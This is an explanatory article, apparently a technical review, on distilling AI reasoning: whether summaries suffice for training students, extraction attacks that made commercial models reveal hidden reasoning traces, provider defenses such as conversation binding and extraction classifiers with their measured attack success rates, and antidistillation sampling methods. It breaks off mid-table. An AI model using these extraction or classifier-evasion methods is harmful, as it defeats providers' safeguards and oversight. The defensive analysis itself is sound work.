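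After fine-tuning, the student trained on the expanded traces scored lower than the one trained on the originals, but after reinforcement learning there was "essentially no gap" between them on these two tests. The expanding model was not the source of the improvement, because a student trained on traces it wrote without access to the summaries ended up no better than with reinforcement learning alone.

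The researchers repeated the experiment with three commercial teachers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They obtained the hidden traces of Claude and GPT-5 mini through an extraction attack, so they could compare the students directly. Again, the students performed similarly after reinforcement learning. Google had already blocked the attack, so the researchers had no full-trace student to compare for Gemini. On GSM8K, the easier test, the summaries from GPT-5 mini and Gemini led to slightly worse results, but those from Claude led to better results than the full traces. The researchers shared their findings with all three companies before publication.

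The explanation is the head start that fine-tuning gives to reinforcement learning. If a student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If the student solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 6% for p = 0.1%, 47% for p = 1% and 96% for p = 5%. A flawed, rebuilt trace that raises p from 0.1% to 1% can therefore turn a problem the student rarely solves into one it can practice on. Reinforcement learning then makes the success reliable. The measurements fit this account, since fine-tuning improved the student's chance of success over many attempts more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning improved its single-attempt accuracy more.

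These effects are small, and the student model is weak. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The best student scored only about 5 points higher than the one without distillation, so a loss of a third of that benefit could easily go undetected on this test. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only mathematics and small models. They lacked the computing power to train larger students with reinforcement learning, and they avoided the companies' strongest models partly for safety reasons.

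### Why the companies found a gap

The companies' results do not necessarily contradict those of Javaheri and colleagues. The experiments may have compared different things. The reports on Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests describe students trained on summaries and do not mention any rebuilding. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that rebuilding alone could explain much of the gap.

The tasks also differed. The students' responses in Javaheri and colleagues' math experiments fit within 2,048 tokens, whereas R1's traces in the trace-inversion study averaged about 6,100. A summary of a short solution can mention every step. But fixing a bug in a large program involves many small decisions, such as which file to open, what a failed test means and when to abandon an idea, and a summary is likely to omit most of them. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, rebuilt traces helped less with programming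 than with science problems, although the same was true of R1's real traces.

Javaheri and colleagues expect their attack to also work on coding agents, because an agent produces many visible intermediate outputs besides its summaries. That is reasonable, but they have not tested it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both found that full traces help more in coding.

Student size could matter because a small model may not be able to use the extra detail in a full trace. In one of Javaheri and colleagues' side experiments, switching to a newer teacher, Qwen3-14B, lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 80.1% to 54.4%. The researchers cite earlier work showing that students can struggle to learn from much more capable teachers. A larger student might benefit more from full traces, which would widen the gap between training on traces and training on summaries.

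The amount of reinforcement learning probably matters too. OpenAI used only a little, and an attempt at a software task takes far more computation than an attempt at a short math problem. With fewer attempts, a student that starts out better keeps more of its advantage. With 8 attempts instead of 64, a student with p = 5% has a 34% chance of at least one success, while one with p = 1% has an 8% chance. Harder problems could have a similar effect. When Javaheri and colleagues gave their students a second round of training on harder questions, a small gap appeared between the student trained on full traces and the one trained on expanded summaries.

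Summaries therefore probably slow a distiller down most on long software tasks, where each attempt is expensive, and least on short math problems. A stronger test would train a large student on rebuilt traces and give it a long run of reinforcement learning on software tasks. Until someone publishes such a test, Anthropic's 8.6 points are better read as what a distiller loses by using summaries naively than as the lasting difference between two finished models.

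A provider could also withhold the summaries. In the R1 experiment, where the rebuilding model had learned from a weak model, this would have lowered the distiller's JEEBench score by 6.6 points. When the target was GPT-5.4 mini and R1 supplied the examples, it lowered scores by only 1 to 4 points across the three tests. The extra protection would therefore shrink as open-weight models improve.

Shortening the answers too would remove more information, but customers need the answers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof. A distiller might send the same request, and leaving out steps would harm both of them.

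### What users lose

Customers pay for reasoning they cannot read. The API for GPT-5.4 mini reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing, and OpenAI charges $4.50 per million output tokens. A reasoning trace would be about 2,500 tokens long and cost about one cent, based on the median summary length and compression that Zhang and colleagues measured. That is little for a single question, but an agent may reason thousands of times during a project. Its owner can see how many tokens it used but cannot tell whether it was doing useful work or repeating the same mistake.

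The more serious loss is that developers can't supervise agents as well. O'Shei argues that developers need traces to follow an agent through a complex task, because the reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong. A developer who sees it in time can stop the agent before it does something destructive. O'Shei concedes that traces are not completely reliable. Customers can still see the agent's actions and read the summaries, and the provider can monitor the hidden traces. But the summary in the vector problem contained none of the calculations, so it would not have helped anyone find an error in the algebra. The provider also may not know what a particular customer would consider a mistake, such as deleting a file that the customer's other programs depend on.

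An honest user cannot solve this problem by expanding the summary. A rebuilt trace is useful for training as long as its reasoning is sound, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a distiller does not need it to match the teacher's reasoning. But someone investigating why an agent deleted a file needs to know what the agent actually wrote beforehand, and a plausible reconstruction could mislead them.

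## Keeping hidden reasoning from being extracted

Customers cannot read a hidden reasoning trace, but an encrypted copy often passes through their computers because many tasks take more than one request. An agent that fixes a program, for example, might read a file, run a test and then change the code. After each step, the developer's software sends the model the result and the whole conversation so far, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools the model may use, and the earlier messages. The software often sends back the encrypted reasoning too, because without it the model would have to work out its plan again.

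According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, the API returns each reasoning trace as an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it for Claude to read.

Encryption keeps the customer from reading the stored block, but the model has to read its contents to continue and can repeat what it has read. In 2026, distillers extracted hidden reasoning from commercial models without breaking OpenAI's encryption, and providers have since responded with new guards.

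The guards protect full reasoning traces, which are more useful than summaries for training a student model. OpenAI compared students trained on each. With the largest allowance of reasoning tokens, the student trained on full traces scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the one trained on summaries scored 26.2%, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

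### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's preserved thinking allows a thinking block to be used only to continue the conversation that produced it. When a client sends a block back, the API checks that the system prompt, tools and messages before it are the same as when Claude wrote it.

A standard way to build such a check is to use a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The provider's software computes the hash of everything that precedes a trace and seals it inside the encrypted block. When the block comes back in a new request, the software recomputes the hash from that request. If even one character of the preceding text has changed, the two hashes won't match.

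If the conversation has changed, Anthropic's API returns an error. Developers can have the API remove the affected blocks instead. Claude then answers without that reasoning, and the response lists the removed blocks. OpenAI's API drops reasoning automatically when someone edits an earlier message, as O'Shei describes.

Both companies also prevent older models with weaker safeguards from reading a newer model's reasoning traces. On Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic also restricts each encrypted reasoning block to the account that created it and any linked accounts. Accounts in the same organization are linked automatically. This restriction makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban. It also protects honest customers if their transcripts leak, because the encrypted blocks may contain private information.

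Anthropic introduced the check on edited conversations in stages. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because the company sees the most distillation from new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to everyone. The exemption gives established customers time to adapt, but it means that only the other defenses apply to their traffic on the four earlier models.

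### Refusals and classifiers

Binding does little to protect the reasoning behind the current answer, because the model has just written that reasoning and is using it in the conversation where it belongs. Protecting that reasoning depends on how the model behaves and on the filters around the model.

OpenAI trains its models to recognize and refuse attempts to obtain hidden reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞, the training material includes attacks that worked in the past, and the company also aims to keep the model answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Refusing all such requests would protect the reasoning well but make the model much less useful to people such as students and programmers, who often ask how it reached an answer.

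OpenAI then uses classifiers, models that sort text into categories. One looks for extraction attempts in requests, and another looks for leaked reasoning in responses and in the values the model passes to outside tools. OpenAI advises other developers to do the same, and to record successful attacks and retry them whenever they update a defense.

Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier. In a typical two-stage design, the first stage takes little compute and screens all traffic, and a more thorough second stage re-examines whatever the first flags. If the first stage wrongly flags 2% of legitimate requests and the second clears 95% of those, the system blocks 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of legitimate requests. But both stages have to detect a real extraction attempt to block it, so if each detects 97.5% of the attempts it sees, together they catch about 95%.

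Those numbers are only an illustration, but Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of honest requests it wrongly blocks, below 0.1%. 许 reports that the classifier runs on Anthropic's main commercial models, including Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and that the company considers it nearly as strong as its safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

### How well the guards work

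OpenAI tested its guards by having six AI models attack them. Each attacking model saw only what an outside customer would see, and adapted its approach to the responses it received. This makes the test harder than one with a fixed list of attacks. The table gives the average success rates OpenAI published.

| Reasoning under attack | GPT-6 Astra with its launch guards | GPT-6.2 Astra with updated guards |
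|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The success rate fell about 270-fold for earlier reasoning but only about 25-fold for current reasoning. This gap would be expected if binding caused much of the drop for earlier reasoning, since binding protects only reasoning that comes back from an earlier request. The test can't confirm this because the two columns differ in both the model and the guards. OpenAI has since begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra too, so the 54.0% figure describes that model at launch.

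An average over six attackers can also hide large differences among them. If five never succeeded and the sixth succeeded 5.4% of the time, the average would still be 0.9%. A real distiller would use the most successful method.

Even at a 0.9% success rate, a distiller who can keep trying will obtain some traces. Collecting 10,000 of them, about as many as Zhang and colleagues used to train their student, would take roughly 1.1 million attempts, compared with 44,000 at the old rate, and each attempt may take several requests. A campaign as large as Alibaba's could send that many requests, but more than 99% of the attempts would fail, giving the provider plenty of evidence for finding the accounts behind them.

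Anthropic says it has early evidence, from actual use rather than a simulated attack, that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

This figure reflects what real distillers did, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a new method that escaped its classifiers would look like an improvement. The count also covers only the company's own infrastructure, while customers can also reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic was banning accounts and tightening limits at the same time, so the figure does not show how much the classifier or preserved thinking achieved alone.

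The remaining traces could still help a distiller. One who previously extracted a million traces would now get between 10,000 and 100,000, and 10,000 were enough to help the small student in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Larger students and harder skills may need far more, so a 100-fold cut probably hinders a distiller much more than a 10-fold cut.

### Why most blocked requests may be honest

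A classifier with a false-positive rate below 0.1% can still flag mostly ordinary requests, because extraction attempts are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 10,000 are extraction attempts. A classifier that catches 95% of the attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests would flag 9,500 attempts and 99,990 ordinary requests. Fewer than 9% of the flagged requests would be real attempts.

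In general, if a share π of all requests are attempts, the classifier catches a share s of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flagged requests that are real attempts = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The answer depends heavily on π, which rises during a large campaign. The next table uses the same classifier and the same 100 million requests.

| Extraction attempts | Attempts caught | Honest requests flagged | Real attempts among flagged requests |
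|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 95,000 | 99,900 | 48.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 99,000 | 90.6% |

Catching more attempts would hardly help in the first row. Even if the classifier caught all 10,000, only 9.1% of the requests it flagged would be real attempts. Lowering the false-positive rate would help much more, since at 0.01%, about 49% of flagged requests would be real attempts. Anthropic's "below 0.1%" could mean either rate, so a more exact figure would be useful. OpenAI did not publish a false-positive rate with its November results, as 日本時事新聞 points out, so it is unclear how much of its improvement came from refusing more honest questions.

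A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a customer. Blocking one request is a proportionate response, since an honest user can rephrase it, but banning the account would usually punish the wrong person. Repeated flags are better evidence. If false positives were spread at random, an honest account with 1,000 requests would average one flag, and its chance of ten or more would be about one in nine million. But false positives probably cluster. A tutoring service that asks for step-by-step explanations all day could collect many without doing anything wrong.

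### Limits and charges

Anthropic imposes tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning. Since September 24, 2026, it has also charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. 许 describes this as a return to charging for blocked requests, meant to make repeated attempts expensive.

If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a distiller who pays for every attempt spends an average of c/p per trace. At one cent per attempt and a success rate of 0.9%, each trace costs about $1.11, and 10,000 traces cost about $11,000. If failed attempts were free, the 10,000 traces would cost $100.

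A company that trains frontier models can easily afford $11,000, so the charge should deter small distillers more than large ones. Against large distillers, the tighter limits probably matter more, because they restrict the number of attempts no matter how much the distiller is willing to pay.

Honest customers pay the charge too. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that Anthropic can bill a legitimate request even though the model gives no response. If blocked requests cost about as much as others, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that only about 0.1% of customers' total spending goes to wrongly blocked requests. The share could be much larger for the tutoring service.

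The interruption may be more serious than the money. If each request independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, an agent that makes 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Its developer has to write software that detects the block and recovers, or the agent may stop halfway through a job.

Anthropic also loses revenue, because distillers are paying customers. 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. Anthropic argues that the lost revenue gives providers an incentive to do nothing, and that distillers will move to a less protected model unless other companies adopt similar defenses.

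### Rewriting integrations

The checks on edited conversations affect developers who edit for good reasons. Long conversations become slow and expensive, so many programs cut down lengthy tool results or replace old messages with a summary, a practice called compaction. Others insert reminders for the model or change its tools partway through a task. All of these can change the text before a thinking block and so cause an error or the loss of the reasoning.

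A model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work out again whatever it still needs, which takes time and uses more tokens, and its answers may get worse. For example, if an agent has written 40 traces of 2,500 tokens each and the developer's software edits the first message, all 100,000 tokens become unavailable. Anthropic advises developers to drop blocks only as a stopgap while they update their software.

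Both companies offer ways to avoid this. OpenAI recommends that developers add to the end of a conversation without rewriting what came before, and it provides a compaction feature that preserves later reasoning. Anthropic has a similar feature, which summarizes older messages and keeps recent ones word for word. Another Anthropic feature lets developers add or remove tools without editing earlier messages. Both of Anthropic's features are still in beta. Developers who adopt them may save money in the long run, because an unchanged conversation lets the API reuse more of its earlier processing.

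The burden falls mainly on developers who built their own systems for managing long conversations. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as its coding agent Claude Code, don't need to change anything, because the products handle the blocks for them. A competing coding agent may need substantial changes, which would make it more dependent on Anthropic's tools. Even after those changes, some uses remain restricted. A program that starts a task on a new model and hands it to an older one to save money can still pass on the messages, but the older model has to continue without the reasoning behind them.

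## Antidistillation sampling

Hiding a reasoning trace keeps it from honest users as well as from distillers. Antidistillation sampling is meant to let everyone read the trace while making it poor training material. When the teacher has several plausible next tokens, the method favors those that would make a student trained on them worse at a task the provider wants to protect.

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method in April and appeared later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The method was designed so that a student trained on the altered text would do worse on the chosen task than one trained on ordinary text, while the altered text would still be likely under the original teacher.

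### Finding the harmful tokens

The provider estimates the harm with a proxy student. Let x be the text so far, v a candidate for the next token, θ the proxy's weights and ℓ(θ) its loss on the protected task, such as solving math problems. Training on v would change the proxy's weights to make v more likely:

θ′ = θ + η ∇log p_P(v | x; θ).

Here p_P is the proxy's probability, η is a small step size, and ∇ is the gradient, which lists how strongly each weight affects the quantity that follows. The harm from training on v is the resulting rise in the task loss,

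Δ(v) = ℓ(θ′) − ℓ(θ).

Computing this directly would take far too long. A vocabulary can contain 150,000 tokens, and the provider would have to update the proxy and test it on the whole task for each token, then repeat the process for every position in the text.

Savani and colleagues avoid this in two steps. For a very small η, the harm per unit of step size is approximately

Δ(v) / η ≈ g · ∇log p_P(v | x; θ), where g = ∇ℓ(θ).

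The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Moving the weights along g raises the task loss fastest, so the result is positive when training on v would push the proxy's weights in a direction that raises that loss. Since g does not depend on v, the provider needs to compute it only once.

The same product is also a directional derivative: the rate at which the proxy's log-probability for v changes as its weights move along g. The provider can estimate that rate by comparing two copies of the proxy, a method called a finite difference:

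Δ̂(v) = [log p_P(v | x; θ + εg) − log p_P(v | x; θ − εg)] / 2ε.

The first copy is slightly worse at the task than the original proxy, and the second is slightly better. If the worse copy gives a token a log-probability of −3.00 and the better copy gives it −3.02, then with ε = 0.01 the result is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1. Savani and colleagues call this number a penalty. The penalty falls on the student, so a token with a high penalty becomes more likely to appear.

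Running each copy once gives the penalties for the whole vocabulary. The published version uses ε = 0.01, because a much smaller value causes rounding errors and a much larger one makes the approximation poor. Computing the derivative exactly gave similar results but made sampling about eight times slower.

The derivation covers one tiny training step on one token, starting from the proxy's original weights. A real student takes many larger steps, and its weights move away from their starting values. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect harm but doesn't guarantee that the harm will add up over a whole training run.

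The same derivative can also steer a teacher toward tokens that leave a recognizable mark in the student, an idea that *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* develops.

### Writing an answer token by token

Before serving any customers, the provider has the teacher write reasoning traces for a set of held-out problems. It uses them to compute g, then saves the two altered copies of the proxy. For each new token, the software runs the teacher once and each copy once, calculates the penalties, and draws the token from

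softmax(log p_T(v | x) / τ + λΔ̂(v)).

The softmax function converts scores into probabilities. The temperature, τ, controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens, and λ sets the strength of the defense, with λ = 0 giving ordinary sampling.

The table shows one step with three possible tokens, τ = 1 and λ = 0.5. The software multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by e^(0.5 × penalty), then divides each result by their sum, 1.366.

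| Token | Teacher's probability | Penalty | After multiplying | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.272 | 0.20 |

Token A is still the most likely, but the most harmful token, C, is now twice as likely as before. Doubling λ to 1 would change the probabilities to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, making A, the teacher's first choice, the least likely.

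At most positions in a long answer, one token is much more likely than the others, so antidistillation sampling changes the text mainly where several continuations are plausible. If 100 positions in a trace looked like the one in the table, ordinary sampling would choose the most harmful token at about 10 of them, and antidistillation sampling at about 20. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so an odd choice affects the text that follows.

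Very unlikely tokens can gain far more. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 and λ times its penalty is 5, its probability rises to about 1.5%. Over 100 such positions, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 1% to 77%. This is how words unrelated to the question can end up in a solution.

The extra computation is the same for every λ. Savani and colleagues used a proxy about half the size of the teacher and ran it twice per token, which roughly doubled the computation. A smaller proxy would add less.

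### The effect on students

The teacher in the main experiments was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is itself a distilled model. The proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Savani and colleagues compared the method with raising the temperature, which also makes the teacher's text noisier and less accurate.

On GSM8K, a grade-school math test, a mild setting of antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% and the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same one point did not lower the student's. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy by 4 points and the student's from 52% to 40%.

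Stronger settings did more damage to both models. Kolter (2025), in a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, reported that with the teacher at 80% on GSM8K, the student scored about 45% instead of 62%. With the teacher at 70%, the student did no better than it had before distillation. Raising the temperature had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to about 20%.

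In their conference slides, Savani and colleagues summarize the tradeoff as a 15-point loss in teacher accuracy for a 30-point loss in student accuracy. Libon and colleagues describe a similar ratio, with losses of about 20% for the teacher and 40% for the student. But the slides also show that the ratio varied widely between tests. When the teacher lost 5 points, the student lost from about 3 to about 20.

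To test whether calculating the penalties mattered, the researchers also shuffled them among the tokens and flipped their signs at random. This kept the amount of disturbance the same but removed its direction. The shuffled penalties were a stronger comparison than temperature, but the real penalties still worked better, so the method does more than add noise.

### From the proxy to another student

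A defense built around one proxy is useful only if it also harms students that the provider has never seen. The main experiment tested this by using a proxy and a student from different companies' model families. Savani and colleagues got broadly similar results when all the models were Qwen or all were Llama.

During training, the student's loss on the altered traces fell as usual, while its loss on the held-out problems rose. A distiller who watched only the training loss would miss the damage, but a routine test on other problems would reveal it.

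Dao, Nguyen and colleagues later tested antidistillation sampling on three student models in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026). The table shows the models' GSM8K scores at the weakest and strongest settings.

| Student | Weakest setting | Strongest setting | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (also the proxy) | 77.7 | 54.3 | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0 | 38.6 | 22.4 |
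| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 39.1 | 29.7 | 9.4 |

Llama lost almost as much as the model that served as the proxy, so using the student itself as the proxy would have added little protection. By contrast, the altered probabilities that Fang and colleagues tested harmed the student more when it was also the proxy. Gemma lost fewer points, but it also started from a lower score.

These students had at most 3 billion parameters. A company training a frontier model would use a student hundreds of times larger, and the harm may not carry over from a small proxy to one that large. The students also received no training after fine-tuning, whereas Javaheri and colleagues later tested some that were then trained with reinforcement learning.

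### What the traces look like

At mild settings, a reader would find most of the text normal. Savani and colleagues show an example from a setting where the teacher's accuracy is 82%. The teacher is solving a problem about a girl named Betty who is saving for a $100 wallet. Its arithmetic is right apart from one slip, "1000 minus 95", which it corrects at once. Near the end, the teacher calls her "Stingy Betty" for no reason and inserts the word "beverage".

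At 71%, the oddities are much easier to notice. A solution about a painter's sales begins by repeating "fiber", then contains an apology that its main role is to provide XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call one another. The rest solves the problem correctly. At 28%, the traces mix English with Chinese characters and nonsense about rodents and alcohol, although the example still ends with the right answer.

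Correct answers after such text partly reflect how the researchers measured accuracy. They added the opening of a final answer to the trace and had the teacher complete it, a technique called answer forcing. A trace that went off topic or became incoherent could therefore still count as a success, while a customer reading the same response might give up before reaching the answer.

Kolter said some of the changes are too subtle to see, but he called the work "not a practical approach yet" and was sure distillers could get around it with filters. A follow-up, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), tries to make altered traces harder to detect.

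### Conflict-aware logit adapters

Dao and colleagues aimed to keep the text fluent and avoid running a proxy for every token. Their method, published in October 2026 and abbreviated CALA, trains the defense into a small add-on to the teacher. This adapter reads the teacher's last internal state, h, and computes a correction to the logits:

new logits = original logits + δA(h).

A is the adapter, and δ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the defense. The teacher's own weights do not change, so δ = 0 restores the original model exactly.

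The adapter trains on the teacher's solutions to 6,800 math problems. Each round of training temporarily moves the proxy's weights a small step in the direction that makes it worse at imitating those solutions, then trains the adapter to shift the teacher's probabilities toward the worsened proxy's. Positions where the proxy's next-token prediction is less certain get more weight, because the teacher's wording can change more there.

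Other parts of the training keep the teacher useful. One keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones. Another keeps them close to the predictions from a middle layer of the teacher, which Dao and colleagues expect to favor smooth, natural wording. All of these comparisons use only the 50 most likely tokens, so training does little to make the adapter promote very unlikely words.

Keeping the teacher useful and making its text hard to learn from can pull the adapter in opposite directions. Call the gradient for usefulness g_u and the gradient for protection g_a. The adapter's update is g_u + c g_a, with

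c = max(0, 0.5 − r), where r = (g_u · g_a) / (g_a · g_a).

The ratio r measures how much protection the usefulness update already provides. If r = 0.7, c is 0 and the software adds no correction. If r = 0.2, c is 0.3. If r = −0.4, the two gradients conflict and c rises to 0.9. Dao and colleagues prove that this correction is the smallest that gives every update a set minimum of progress toward protection.

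They compared the methods with the same teacher and Llama student as Savani and colleagues. The table gives average GSM8K scores over three runs. GPT-4o mini rated the fluency of the traces from 1 to 100, ignoring whether the answers were correct. The student scored 43.5% before distillation.

| Method | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, τ = 0.9 | 89.4 | 57.5 | 97.3 |
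| Ordinary sampling, τ = 1.5 | 59.8 | 56.1 | 37.4 |
| Antidistillation sampling, weakest | 89.2 | 60.5 | 96.4 |
| Second setting | 84.5 | 56.3 | 88.5 |
| Third setting | 79.1 | 50.8 | 64.5 |
| Strongest | 66.3 | 40.4 | 36.6 |
| CALA, weakest | 89.4 | 56.1 | 97.5 |
| Second setting | 83.0 | 52.2 | 94.1 |
| Third setting | 79.9 | 47.7 | 87.5 |
| Strongest | 68.2 | 39.2 | 79.3 |

At similar teacher accuracy, students trained on CALA's output scored 3 to 4.5 points lower at the first three settings. At the strongest setting, results varied too much between runs to show which method did better. CALA's text also stayed much more fluent, but the scoring rules somewhat exaggerate the difference because they put any trace with even one Chinese character in the lowest category.

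CALA's traces also have faults. In one example at 79% teacher accuracy, the teacher opens with "absurd first, I'll calculate total current milk" and then repeats its whole reasoning as the answer. At 65%, another trace consists of about a thousand blank lines followed by a wrong answer.

CALA did better than antidistillation sampling against Gemma at all four settings. But against Qwen2.5-3B, the two methods were close at the mild settings, and antidistillation sampling was clearly stronger at the harsher ones. Antidistillation sampling also produced the lowest student score on MMLU, 43.6% compared with CALA's 47.0%.

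The contribution of the conflict-aware update is also uncertain. In single runs with the teacher scoring about 65% to 67%, removing the update raised the student's score from 34.2% to 42.0%. But the full method averaged 39.2% over three runs at that setting, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so chance could explain much of the difference.

### How much accuracy the protection costs

The next table compares the accuracy each model lost. For Dao and colleagues' results, the losses are relative to ordinary sampling at τ = 0.9.

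| Method | Tested by | Test | Teacher's loss (points) | Student's loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Savani and colleagues | GSM8K | 1 | 9 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Savani and colleagues | MMLU | 4 | 12 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Dao and colleagues | GSM8K | 10.3 | 6.7 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Dao and colleagues | MMLU | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| CALA | Dao and colleagues | GSM8K | 6.4 | 5.3 |
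| CALA | Dao and colleagues | GSM8K | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| CALA | Dao and colleagues | MMLU | 6.5 | 4.2 |

In the original experiments, the student's score fell several times as much as the teacher's. In the later experiments, the two scores fell by roughly the same amount, and the mildest form of antidistillation sampling offered no protection. The student trained on its output scored 3 points higher than the one trained on ordinary text.

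Dao and colleagues had an interest in beating the older method and may not have tuned it well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, increasing the older method's strength barely affected the teacher or the student, which suggests that something was wrong with the setup. However, CALA also cost the student only about one point for each point the teacher lost, and its developers had every reason to show it at its best. The ratio of 9 points to 1 should therefore not be taken as typical.

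The two groups agree more closely on how far the teacher's accuracy must fall to remove the whole benefit of distillation. On GSM8K, it has to drop from about 90% to 70% or a little below, which roughly triples the number of wrong answers. Few customers would accept that many errors on grade-school math problems. Even the 80% setting doubles the number of errors. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also found that antidistillation sampling made the teacher less accurate on general knowledge tests.

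Accuracy does not measure the quality of the reasoning, which a visible trace is meant to show. Dao and colleagues checked traces for 50 GSM8K problems by hand, without knowing which method had produced them, with the teacher at about 79% accuracy. The reasoning was fully valid in 36 of CALA's traces and 31 of antidistillation sampling's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the correct answers, 6 of CALA's 42 and 9 of antidistillation sampling's 40 had flawed or incomplete reasoning. They do not report checking the undefended teacher's traces in this way, so some of these flaws may not be caused by the defenses.

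Antidistillation sampling also makes responses slower. In Dao and colleagues' measurements, a batch of 64 answers took 25.8 seconds without a defense, 31.5 with CALA and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, which also needed nearly twice the memory. Running the proxy accounts for only part of the delay, since tokens generated per second fell by 44%. If both figures come from the same runs, the average answer also grew from about 334 tokens to about 648, presumably because it contained repeated junk. Customers who pay by the token would then pay almost twice as much for a worse answer.

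Both methods lower the teacher's accuracy partly because the teacher continues reasoning from its own altered text. A provider could limit this loss by raising λ or δ only for accounts it suspects, since both can change from one request to the next. But an honest customer under suspicion would then get more wrong answers without warning, whereas they would notice a blocked request.

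## Rewriting responses and retraining the teacher

A provider can let the teacher finish its response and then edit the reasoning trace before the customer sees it. This keeps the final answer unchanged, and the teacher never has to continue from altered text. Alternatively, the provider can retrain the teacher to write reasoning that is hard to learn from.

The table shows what four of these defenses might do to a short invented trace. The trace works out how much two adults and three children pay in total if a ticket costs $12 and children pay half.

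| Version | Trace |
|---|---|
| Original | Hmm, I'll start with the adults. They pay 2 × 12 = 24. The children pay 3 × 12 = 36. Wait, children pay half. So they pay 3 × 6 = 18. The total is 24 + 18 = 42. |
| DOGe | Maybe the adults pay 2 × 12 = 24, but that could be wrong. 12 + 12 is 24, not 25. I am not sure about 36 for the children. 6 + 6 + 6 is probably 18, not 36. The total is 42. |
| PART | The adults pay 24, because 2 × 12 = 24. The children pay 18 rather than 36, because they pay half price and 3 × 6 = 18. The total is 42, because 24 + 18 = 42. |
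| Trace rewriting | The adult subtotal is the twofold multiple of the unit tariff. Aggregating it with the dimidiated juvenile tariff, taken with multiplicity three, yields 42. |
| TraceGuard | They pay 2 × 12 = 24. The children pay 3 × 12 = 36. So they pay 3 × 6 = 18. The total is 24 + 18 = 42. |

### Retraining the last layer

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, retrained only the teacher's last layer, which converts its internal state into a score for every token. The name stands for Defensive Output Generation. Leaving out a temperature setting, training reduces

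loss = −log p_T(target) − λm Σ_v p_T(v) log[p_T(v) / p_P(v)].

p_T and p_P are the teacher's and a proxy student's probabilities, and the target is the next token in a response that the teacher wrote before retraining. The first term keeps the teacher close to its old responses. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so subtracting it pushes the teacher's probabilities away from the proxy's. The switch m is 1 during the reasoning and 0 in the final answer.

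Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.8 and "but" 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.04. If the teacher moves to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence rises to about 0.10. "So" is still more likely, but "but" now appears four times as often as before. A typical trace from the retrained teacher stays coherent but contains extra expressions of doubt and redundant checks.

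The retraining took 100 steps on math problems. The next table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher. ARC and CommonsenseQA are multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
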